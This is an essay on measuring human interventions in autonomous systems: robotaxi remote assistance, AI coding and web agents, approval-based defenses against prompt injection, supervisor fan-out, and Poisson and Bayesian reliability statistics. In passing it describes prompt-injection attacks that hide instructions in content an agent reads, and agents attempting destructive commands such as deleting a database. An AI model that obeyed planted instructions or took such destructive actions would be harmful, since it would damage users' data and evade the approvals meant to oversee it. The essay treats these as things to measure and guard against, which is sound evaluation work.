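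Interiano was replying to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. The replies use the same name for several kinds of help. May Mobility's assistants may approve a driving choice that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behavior, which resembles answering an approval prompt. Waymo's tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle, according to its letter to Markey. A total that combined these tasks would count a cleanliness check the same as help getting around an obstacle.

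Some companies can also move the car remotely. Tesla's staff can drive one at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get off a high-speed road. Waymo classes this as assistance, though a person who sets a car moving is close to taking over. The company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

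Cruise published the most informative figures in November 2023, after the *New York Times* reported that Cruise staff frequently had to help the company's cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes chief executive Kyle Vogt, who wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. It also quotes a spokesperson, who said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that one assistant served 15 to 20 driverless cars.

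Cruise had earlier advertised one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020. The remote sessions in 2023 were about 6,000 times as frequent, so someone who knew only the disengagement figure would have had little idea how often people helped the cars. The two figures count different acts in different years, and a safety driver was present in only one case, so the difference doesn't show that either figure was false or that the cars had deteriorated.

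Cruise's figures also show why frequency and labor need separate measures. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, a session every four to five miles means one every 16 to 20 minutes. At 2% to 4% of driving time, each session lasted roughly 20 to 50 seconds. An assistant overseeing 15 to 20 cars would have been in a session for between 30% and 80% of a shift. Vogt argued that the share of time was so low that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". That is a reasonable argument about labor, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without the help. The spokesperson said cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it, so many sessions may have been precautionary.

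Waymo has published less about frequency. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions occurred, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the car's driving plan. All seven refused to give a frequency, according to his office. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable". Waymo said its requests per mile had fallen materially but gave no figure.

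Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to understanding its software's performance. The car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a person answers. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one published example, it waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route.

This is a good objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to counting the answers that changed what the car did. Markey had also asked for that proportion, but Waymo didn't provide it. A useful disclosure would separate requests sent, requests answered and answers that altered the driving plan.

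Waymo did disclose enough to calculate an upper limit on the time its staff spend assisting cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 staff hours a week, or at most about 11 seconds per mile and just under two minutes per ride. These figures include time spent waiting for requests and the work of a team that handles crashes and the police, so the time spent advising cars must be less.

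At the same assumed speed of 15 miles per hour, Cruise's ratio of one assistant to 15 to 20 cars works out to 12 to 16 seconds of staff time per mile. Waymo therefore seems to have needed less staff time per mile than Cruise did in 2023, but the gap isn't large and depends on the assumed speed. The staffing figures don't measure how often Waymo's cars requested help, since 70 people could handle many short requests or fewer long ones.

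Human help can also cause an error. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car had requested the help, and an intervention count would record it in the same way as advice that prevented a crash.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey responded to the refusals by urging federal safety officials to investigate. His office also announced planned legislation with reporting requirements.

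### Matching the definition to the purpose

The most useful count for reliability is the number of agent errors that someone or something had to put right. It includes refused commands, corrections, repairs, automated blocks and questions the agent could have answered itself, but not routine approvals or changes of mind. In the discount-code session, the count includes the 4 corrections, plus one unnecessary question if the project's notes named the test database. The drawback is that someone has to judge the reason for each intervention.

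To estimate labor, a company should count every act that takes a person's time, whatever the reason, and measure how long each one takes. The share of driving time during which Cruise's cars received remote assistance is a better measure of labor than the number of sessions per mile, although a full account would also include the time that assistants spend waiting.

To assess safety, evaluators need a record of consequences more than a total number of interventions. For each intervention, they should record what harm the agent would probably have caused, whether the person acted before it became irreversible, and whether the intervention itself made things worse. Listing Li and colleagues' gates by type of action helps because it shows which dangerous actions an agent can take without anyone's consent. For example, an agent that asks before every file edit but can send payments freely will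 have a high intervention rate and very little protection against harmful payments.

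## Interventions per task, per step and per hour

The unit of exposure, such as tasks or steps, can greatly change a comparison of intervention rates. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes an agent system that handled work requests on two financial software platforms. People stepped in slightly more often per request on the pricing platform (3.0 times on average) than on the deal-negotiation platform (2.6 times). But pricing requests took fewer rounds of work, an average of 6.7 compared with 9.4. People therefore stepped in about 0.45 times per round for pricing and 0.28 times for deals, which makes the pricing rate about 60% higher.

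Both calculations are correct. A manager staffing next month's requests needs the first, while an engineer looking for the platform where the agent most often goes wrong would learn more from the second. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that operating data can support a claim about a system only if the evaluator specifies the opportunity over which performance was measured, including the denominator.

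### What can change each rate

Interventions per task is the easiest rate to understand, but it depends on how people divide up their work. If a developer asks an agent to move an online shop to a new payment provider and steps in six times, the rate is 6 per task. If the developer splits the same job into six requests and steps in once during each, the rate is 1 per task.

A session lasts from when a person opens the agent until they close it, so its length depends partly on habit. Someone who keeps one session open all day will have more interventions per session than someone who starts a new one for each job. In the live trial of *Wink*, the system that corrects coding agents, interventions per session fell by 4.2% and the agents' execution time per session fell by 4.3%, so interventions per hour of execution hardly changed. The drop in execution time wasn't statistically significant.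 But if it was real, and the sessions contained as much work as before, an hourly rate would not have shown the improvement.

A step is usually one action by the agent, such as a tool call that runs a command or searches a database. One agent may read ten files with a single command while another opens them one at a time. If both need the same number of interventions, the second will have a lower rate per step. An agent stuck in a loop also lowers its rate, because it keeps adding steps until somebody notices.

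*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of all steps taken by the human, who was played by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a human share of 10.9% on research tasks, the lowest of any model on any type of task, but it passed none of the research tasks. GPT-4.1 had a share of 19.9% and passed 66.7%. Claude usually delivered a finished proposal without consulting the simulated human, but the proposals weren't good enough. A low rate per step is therefore hard to interpret without a success rate.

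Counting interventions per consequential decision, such as sending a payment, stops an agent from improving its rate by taking many trivial steps. But someone has to decide which decisions are consequential. In a web-browsing test in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) classed clicking and typing as consequential, but not scrolling. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action averaged about three approvals per task on a code-hosting site, where the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. If they had treated posting a comment as one decision, one approval would have been enough.

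An **agent hour** is an hour the agent spends working. If an agent becomes twice as fast but makes the same mistakes on the same tasks, its interventions per agent hour double.

Calendar hours include time the agent spends waiting. If an agent asks for permission at noon and the developer answers after lunch, the delay lowers the intervention rate per calendar hour. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one AI pipeline, warns that the time between two recorded events isn't necessarily time spent working, and recommends logging execution, queueing and waiting for approval separately.

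Subagents, helper agents that work on parts of a job at the same time, further distort rates based on clock time. Four subagents working for an hour complete four agent hours in one calendar hour, so four interventions in that time amount to one per agent hour or four per calendar hour.

An evaluator can remove the effect of the agent's speed by dividing the number of interventions by the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. METR's time horizons use this scale, and OpenAI groups its tasks by it. However, someone has to estimate the human time. An engineer who knows the code might fix a bug in one hour that would take a newcomer four, and using the newcomer's time makes the agent's intervention rate look four times lower.

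In the invented comparison below, two agents work through the same 20 tasks, and each needs 12 interventions. The second agent works twice as fast, takes half as many steps and always runs two subagents at once.

| Unit | Slower agent: amount | Slower agent: rate | Faster agent: amount | Faster agent: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Step | 1,000 | 0.012 | 500 | 0.024 |
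| Agent hour | 10 | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Calendar hour | 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Hour of human work | 40 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.3 |

The faster agent needs help four times as often per hour, so its supervisor is busier while it runs. But both agents needed the same number of interventions to do the same work.

### The formulas

Suppose the slower agent's 12 interventions fell on 8 of its 20 tasks, and it successfully completed 10 of the other 12 tasks.

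| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with any intervention | Tasks with at least one intervention / all tasks | 8/20 = 40% |
| Interventions per step | Interventions / steps | 12/1,000 = 0.012 |
| Mean time between interventions | Agent working time / interventions | 10 hours/12 = 50 minutes |
| Unassisted completion rate | Tasks completed with no intervention / all tasks | 10/20 = 50% |

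People intervened in 40% of the tasks, and the agent completed 50% without help. It failed the other 10%, two tasks, without anyone intervening. If a company published only the 40%, readers would assume that the agent had succeeded at the other 60%.

Authors use almost the same name for several of these measures. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) defines "human intervention rate" as the share of trials that needed any human action after the initial request, including approvals. *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses "user intervention rate" for how often a user corrects the agent, rolls back a command or otherwise steps in during a task. Wu and colleagues use "human intervention rate" for the share of steps taken by a human.

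Averages also don't show how unevenly interventions are spread across requests. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* reports an average of 2.9 interventions per request but a median of 2, so a minority of requests needed many more interventions than a typical one.

An evaluator can calculate a rate per step by dividing total interventions by total steps or by averaging the rates for each task, and the two methods can give different results. If one task has 1 intervention in 10 steps and another has none in 90, the combined rate is 1/100, or 0.01, but the average of the two tasks' rates, 0.1 and 0, is 0.05. The combined rate gives longer tasks more weight, while the average weights all tasks equally.

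### Approvals and success together

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that take success into account. They were comparing defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. These defenses check consequential actions against a security policy, and a person must approve any action that fails the check.

HITL load, short for "human-in-the-loop load", is the total number of approvals on the tasks that the agent completes successfully. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. If there are n tasks and task i needs vᵢ approvals, then:

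HITL load = sum of vᵢ over the successful tasks

TCR@k = (number of successful tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is an unassisted completion rate that counts only approvals as interventions. With no limit on k, TCR@k is the ordinary success rate. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have given it, so no people took part in the experiments.

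Suppose agents A and B each complete ten tasks. Agent A needs ten approvals in one task and none in the other nine, while agent B needs one approval in every task. Both have a HITL load of 10 and average 1.0 approvals per task, but A has a TCR@0 of 0.9 and B has a TCR@0 of 0. If the limit is one approval per task, A stays at 0.9 and B rises to 1.0. Agent A would suit someone who wants to leave it running overnight and can accept one stalled task. Agent B would finish no tasks overnight, but would suit someone who can check on it once per task.

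The results for GPT-4o showed a similar reversal. Kolluri and colleagues compared a basic agent with FIDES, an existing design that hides untrusted data from the model that plans the work, using the same policy checks for both. With no approvals, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks and the basic agent 38.4%. With one approval allowed per task, the basic agent completed 66.6% and FIDES 54.6%.

Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the HITL load because approvals there would be hard to interpret. In most failed runs, the agent kept trying actions that the policy didn't allow and made no progress. A person would soon have given up on such a run, but in the experiment it continued, so counting those attempts would mostly have measured how long the run was allowed to last.

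But the load omits any actions that a person approves before realizing that a run is hopeless. An agent can also reduce its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8 and the basic agent 39.4, but FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks and the basic agent 72.2%. Part of the reduction is real, because FIDES had a higher TCR@0, which includes failed tasks in its denominator, and so completed more tasks without any help. The rest could come partly from tasks that it failed.

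HITL load is also a total, so it's only comparable between agents that attempted the same tasks. Dividing it by the number of successful tasks helps account for how many tasks were in the set, but not for how difficult they were.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have long measured time as well as counting events. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. From these they calculate attention demand, the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once:

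attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand

If an AI agent needs 3 minutes of help after every 27 minutes of working alone, its attention demand is 3/30, or 0.1. Its fan-out is about 10, because a supervisor could give ten such agents 3 minutes each in every half hour.

Neglect time differs from the mean time between interventions because it ends when the agent's work becomes unacceptable, whether or not anyone notices. If the work becomes unacceptable after 10 minutes and the supervisor intervenes after 40, the neglect time is 10 minutes but the time to intervention is 40.

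A longer neglect time doesn't always save labor. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its attention demand would rise. Similarly, a coding agent might need no corrections if its user first spends two hours writing a specification. An intervention rate wouldn't count those two hours, because writing the initial request isn't an intervention.

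In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested these ideas with people who directed simulated robots through mazes. They first measured neglect time by setting a robot loose and timing how long it made progress, but this overestimated how long people would leave it alone. People saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, and they often didn't trust it to get around small obstacles. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. This fits actual use better, but the result depends on the supervisor as well as the robot.

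The researchers also changed the robots' speed without changing their intelligence or controls. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, activity time fell from 7.21 to 3.26, and the average number of robots a person kept moving fell from 2.54 to 0.89. But the total distance covered per unit of time barely changed, since the speed setting multiplied by the number of moving robots was 7.6 at the slow speed and 8.0 at the fast one. Similarly, a company could make each of its agents three times slower and then advertise that one person can supervise three times as many.

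### When agents have to queue

A fan-out of 10 is possible only if the supervisor has no spare time and the agents need help one at a time. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. A standard queueing model can estimate how long, assuming that working and helping times vary randomly around averages of 27 and 3 minutes. With ten agents, the supervisor is busy 83% of the time, and an agent waits an average of about 6 minutes for 3 minutes of help. With seven agents, the supervisor is busy 64% of the time, and the average wait is about 3 minutes.

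Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. They add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 6-minute wait, the estimate drops from 10 agents to 27/9 + 1, or 4. Four is too low, because four agents would form shorter queues than ten, but ten is too high. The simple formula is least reliable when the number of agents is close to the fan-out or when their problems occur together. For example, if a shared test server breaks, every coding agent that depends on it may stop at once.

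In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Including the delays cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that assisted the operator. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

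This suggests an agent that stops and asks for help may be easier to supervise than one that carries on in the wrong direction, even if both need help equally often. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface that helps developers keep track of several coding agents at once. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people using it completed more jobs, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But they didn't always know how to steer an agent that needed help, and some felt less familiar with the code. Better alerts may therefore help developers respond sooner, but each intervention may take longer.

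### Adding duration and severity

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. They calculate intervention frequency as the number of times a person takes control divided by the total number of actions, and intervention intensity as the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions. The participants they call "takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, but then tended to keep control.

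In two hypothetical 20-action tasks, one user takes over for the last eight actions, and another steps in four times for one action each. The intervention frequency is 1/20, or 0.05, for the first user and 4/20, or 0.2, for the second. The intensity is 8/12, or 0.67, for the first and 4/16, or 0.25, for the second. Compared with the second agent, the first appears to need a quarter as much help when measured by frequency, but more than twice as much when measured by intensity.

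Human minutes per task are an even better measure for estimating labor. Guo and colleagues found that people were in control for an average of 23.9 seconds out of 117 on ten standard tasks, though they may have spent much of the remaining time watching the agent.

Time is a poor guide to severity. Suppose a team makes 50 cosmetic corrections in one month. The next month, it makes 20 and also stops the agent from deleting a customer database. The number of interventions falls from 50 to 21. But if the team gives each cosmetic correction a weight of 1 and the prevented deletion a weight of 100, the weighted total rises from 50 to 120. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, and with a weight of 10 the total would fall to 30. Publishing a separate count for each level of severity lets readers apply their own weights.

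Severity also matters when one approval replaces several. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, can ask a person to vouch for an email containing ten jobs instead of approving each job separately. This cuts the number of interventions from ten to one, but one mistaken approval could allow ten harmful actions.

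## The statistics of intervention counts

Interventions come at irregular times, so an agent that needed 4 in 200 hours could easily need 2 or 7 in the next 200, even with the same software, supervisor and kind of work. Anyone quoting its rate should therefore also say how far off it might be.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen at a constant average rate and that each one makes the next neither more nor less likely. If an agent needs λ interventions per hour on average, the probability that it needs exactly k of them in T hours is:

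P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The best estimate of the intervention rate λ is the number of interventions divided by the number of agent hours. Four interventions in 200 agent hours give a rate of 0.02 per hour, or a mean time between interventions of 50 hours. The same calculation works with tasks or steps in place of hours.

An agent that needs 4 interventions in 200 hours has an observed rate of 0.02 per hour, but an exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.0054 to 0.051. At the top of that range, the agent would have had only a 2.5% chance of needing 4 or fewer interventions, and at the bottom it would have had the same chance of needing 4 or more. The mean time between interventions could therefore be as short as about 20 hours or as long as about 183, so a manager who had planned for one interruption every 50 hours might get one every 20.

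The margin shrinks as the number of interventions grows:

| Interventions counted | 95% interval for the expected number | Interval relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | −73% to +156% |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | −39% to +54% |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | −19% to +22% |

A common shortcut, the normal approximation, adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of the count. It works well for 100 interventions, but for 4 it gives a range of 0.08 to 7.92. If those 4 occurred over 200 hours, the mean time between interventions could be anywhere from 25 to 2,500 hours.

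All these intervals account only for chance. For the 2025 disengagement reports, the exact method gives a range of 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and 16,600 to 22,400 for Waymo. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain Zoox's lead, but different roads or different instructions to drivers still could.

Waymo publishes exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates. It recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes, because differences in miles between crashes are hard to compare. Mean time between interventions has the same problem for agents. Raising it from 5 hours to 10 reduces interventions by ten per 100 hours of work, but the same 5-hour increase from 50 to 55 reduces them by only about 0.2.

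### Counts of zero and rare disasters

If an agent works for 200 hours and nobody intervenes, its estimated rate is zero, which is not credible. An agent with a true rate of 0.015 per hour would have a 5% chance of the same result. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the rate is below about 0.015 per hour, or one intervention every 67 hours. The agent with 4 interventions might be just as reliable, since its confidence interval also includes 0.015 per hour.

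The rule of three approximates this calculation. If no events occur in T hours, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. To show that an agent deletes important data in fewer than one session in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 sessions in a row without such a deletion. Someone would also have to check the sessions, because an error the supervisor missed would not be counted.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, does the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

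That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. The same count applies to any event that follows the Poisson model, so an evaluator who wanted this precision for an agent with 0.02 interventions per hour would need to observe about 4,800 hours of the agent's work. A better agent would take longer to measure.

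Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. If they had 20% fewer deaths per mile, a company that drove 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND model relies on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. But 5 billion miles would produce about 43 deaths at the assumed rate, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well, and the 275-million-mile figure comes from an exact formula.

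Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish how many deaths the cars would cause before they were released. Fleets have since grown, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the figure for the easiest case. At its recent pace of about four million miles a week, reaching 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. Waymo also drove most of its miles after opening the service to passengers, so those miles could not inform the decision to open it.

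Companies can learn sooner about events that happen more often. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a company can show that it matches the human injury rate after 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The exact confidence interval for a count of 3 extends up to 8.8, far below 58, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

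An evaluator of AI agents could count destructive commands that someone stopped in time, instead of waiting for a disaster. This helps only if attempts and disasters rise and fall together. For example, a company that installs a better filter may prevent more disasters while the agent attempts just as many destructive commands.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose one agent needs 12 interventions in 200 hours and a newer one needs 6 in the same number of hours. If their true rates were equal, each of the 18 interventions would be as likely to come from one agent as from the other, like 18 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, would then happen 24% of the time. Researchers call this probability the two-sided p-value, and conventionally want it below 5% before they call a difference established.

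The newer agent may not have halved the intervention rate, since the 95% interval for the comparison runs from a rate 85% lower than the old agent's to one 44% higher. The test was also too small to show that the two agents are equally good. If the new agent does need half as many interventions, an evaluator would have to run each agent for roughly 800 hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

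Collecting more data on the old agent alone doesn't help much. Even if its rate were known to be exactly 12 interventions per 200 hours, the newer agent's 6 would still give a p-value of about 0.09. Waymo gives the example of an exam that 10 of the 20 students in a class fail, compared with 30% of the 1,000 students in the district. The difference isn't statistically significant, and comparing the class with 100,000 students across the state hardly changes the result, because most of the uncertainty comes from the class.

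Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A team that compares 20 new versions with the old one should expect about one p-value below 5% even if none of them is better or worse. A team also raises its chance of a false alarm if it looks at a dashboard every morning and stops the test on the first day the difference looks significant.

### When the task mix changes

A rate can also mislead when there are plenty of interventions, because people tend to give harder work to an agent as it improves. In this invented example, an agent does 100 tasks in each of two periods:

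| Task type | Tasks, period one | Interventions per task | Tasks, period two | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Long | 10 | 2.0 | 50 | 1.5 |
| All | 100 | 0.38 | 100 | 0.80 |

In period two, the agent needed intervention less often on both short and long tasks, yet its overall intervention rate more than doubled because it had five times as many long tasks. Interventions fell from 18 to 5 on short tasks and rose from 20 to 75 on long ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

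The simplest remedy is to stratify by publishing a separate rate for each type of task. An evaluator who wants a single number can standardize by applying both periods' rates to the same task mix. With period one's mix, the new agent would need 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24 interventions per task, 37% fewer than the old agent's 0.38. With period two's mix, the new agent needs 0.80 per task, 27% fewer than the 1.10 the old agent would have needed. Both answers are legitimate, so the evaluator has to state which mix they used, and ideally choose it before seeing the results.

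Waymo standardizes its comparison with human drivers. Its benchmark for human crashes with a reported injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco should expect more crashes even if its software stayed the same. Within each city, Waymo weights the human crash rates by how much its own cars drive in each area. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. An agent developer faces the same limit, because standardizing requires knowing the number of tasks of each type, including those in which nobody intervened.

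The developer must also classify tasks without looking at how the agent did. If "long" means the agent ran for over an hour, a faster agent will turn some long tasks into short ones. These may be harder than the other short tasks and easier than the remaining long ones, so the intervention rate could rise in both groups even though the agent has improved. Classifying tasks by an estimate of how long a skilled person would take avoids this.

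Stratifying leaves fewer interventions in each group, which weakens each comparison. If the figures in the table came from a real trial instead of being known rates, neither improvement would be statistically significant on its own. Dividing the tasks into ten types would weaken each comparison further.

### Where the Poisson model fails

Interventions tend to cluster. An agent that has misread a request may need several corrections in a row, and some users intervene far more readily than others. On the two financial platforms discussed earlier, requests had a mean of 2.9 interventions and a median of 2. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a median of 3, so the lower observed median is weak evidence of clustering.

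Clustering makes Poisson intervals too narrow. The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the number of interventions per session equals the mean. If 100 sessions have 40 interventions, the mean is 0.4, but the variance might be 1.6, four times what the model assumes. The interval should then be about twice as wide, and the 40 interventions provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

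The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the underlying rate vary between sessions. If the mean is μ, the variance becomes μ + αμ², where α measures the extra variation (7.5 in this example). A hierarchical model also estimates where the variation comes from, by giving each user and each type of task its own rate. When a user has only two sessions, the model moves that user's estimate toward the average, since two sessions are weak evidence. This approach is most useful when a few people supply most of the data. A thousand sessions from five developers may give a precise rate for those five but predict the next customer's rate poorly.

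Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model one way that failures cluster. They distinguish the software's overall probability of failure from its probability of failing again immediately after a failure. For an agent that builds each step on the last, the probability of failing again could be much higher than the overall probability.

Interventions can also change what the agent does next. One early correction might prevent five later mistakes, or it might confuse the agent and cause more. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the time to the first intervention, which no earlier intervention could affect, but this ignores data from the rest of the session. A recurrent-event model uses all the data and can let the rate depend on how many interventions have already happened and how recently.

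Statisticians call a session censored if it ends before anyone intervenes, because the evaluator knows only that the first intervention would have come later. In a hypothetical set of ten sessions, users first intervene after an average of 30 minutes in six of them, and end the other four after 20 minutes without intervening. The 30-minute average ignores the 80 minutes of work in those four sessions. Dividing all 260 minutes by the six interventions gives about 43 minutes, which is the correct estimate if the intervention rate is constant and the four users left for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, such as a scheduled meeting.

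But if those four people gave up because the agent was getting nowhere, their sessions raise the agent's score under that calculation when they should lower it. Counting the four sessions as failures gives 260/10, or 26 minutes. An evaluator who doesn't know why people left should publish both figures, 43 and 26 minutes.

Developers often update an agent while measuring it, so its average intervention rate covers a mixture of versions. A reliability-growth model assumes that failures become rarer as developers fix faults. In one simple version, total interventions grow with the square root of the hours worked, so an agent with 10 interventions in its first 100 hours would have 20 after 400. Its average over the whole period is 0.05 per hour, but its current rate is 0.025.

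*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) fitted a growth model to Waymo's disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 and used the results to design further tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combined growth models with recalibration, which adjusts new forecasts based on the errors in earlier ones. Recalibration can correct a consistent error, but it doesn't solve the problem discussed earlier, that the latest update may have broken the trend.

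### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no knowledge of a car's safety before it is driven on the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers usually have some grounds for confidence by then, such as simulation results or a simple, verified safety system that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. Bayesian methods combine such prior beliefs with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify a belief that detailed. When failures are rare, the unjustified details can determine the answer.

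Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less. The assessor provides a target failure rate, their confidence that the system already meets it, and the lowest realistic failure rate. They also enter the test results and the failure rate they want to rule out. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs. The method finds the least favorable one, so it gives the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with the beliefs and the test results.

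If the tests produced no failures, the formula is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε is the target rate, p is the rate to rule out and n is the number of miles driven. In the least favorable case, all the assessor's doubt falls on p, the unacceptable rate that is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Over 69 million miles, a car that was only as safe as a human driver would have a 47% chance of causing no deaths, so a clean record cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. An assessor who starts only 10% confident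 needs 476 million miles.

The same formula works for agents if n is the number of sessions. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its agent causes serious damage in no more than one session in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. It needs about 830 sessions without serious damage, whereas the rule of three would require 3,000.

The 90% is hard to justify. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety by one of the researchers behind the method, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that support some confidence in advance, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. For an AI agent, the best basis for confidence is probably a simple safeguard outside the language model, such as permissions that prevent the agent from deleting the live database. Engineers can check those permissions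 much more thoroughly than the model's judgment.

Failures during testing greatly increase the mileage that the conservative method requires. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method required 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the RAND approach required 5 billion. Their method also can't support a claim stricter than the original target, however long the system runs without a failure, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no reason to expect anything better.

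A bare count of failures can also produce too much confidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous maneuver. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can regain 95% confidence if it then runs long enough without failing again. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who also knows which kind of failure occurred can never regain that confidence. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor may never fail in that way, and if so, this monitor can't be good.

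If there is evidence for it, the second assessor can recover by adding the belief that even good monitors have a small chance of making each kind of error. The first assessor would never notice that this belief was needed. Recording the kind of failure in an intervention log therefore helps engineers fix it and can also reveal an assumption that a total would hide.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it must drive 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The figure can be higher because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but has no prior belief about the new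 one except how it compares with the old. A developer who replaces the model inside an agent every few weeks would need strong evidence each time that the new version is no worse, or the earlier testing would count for little.

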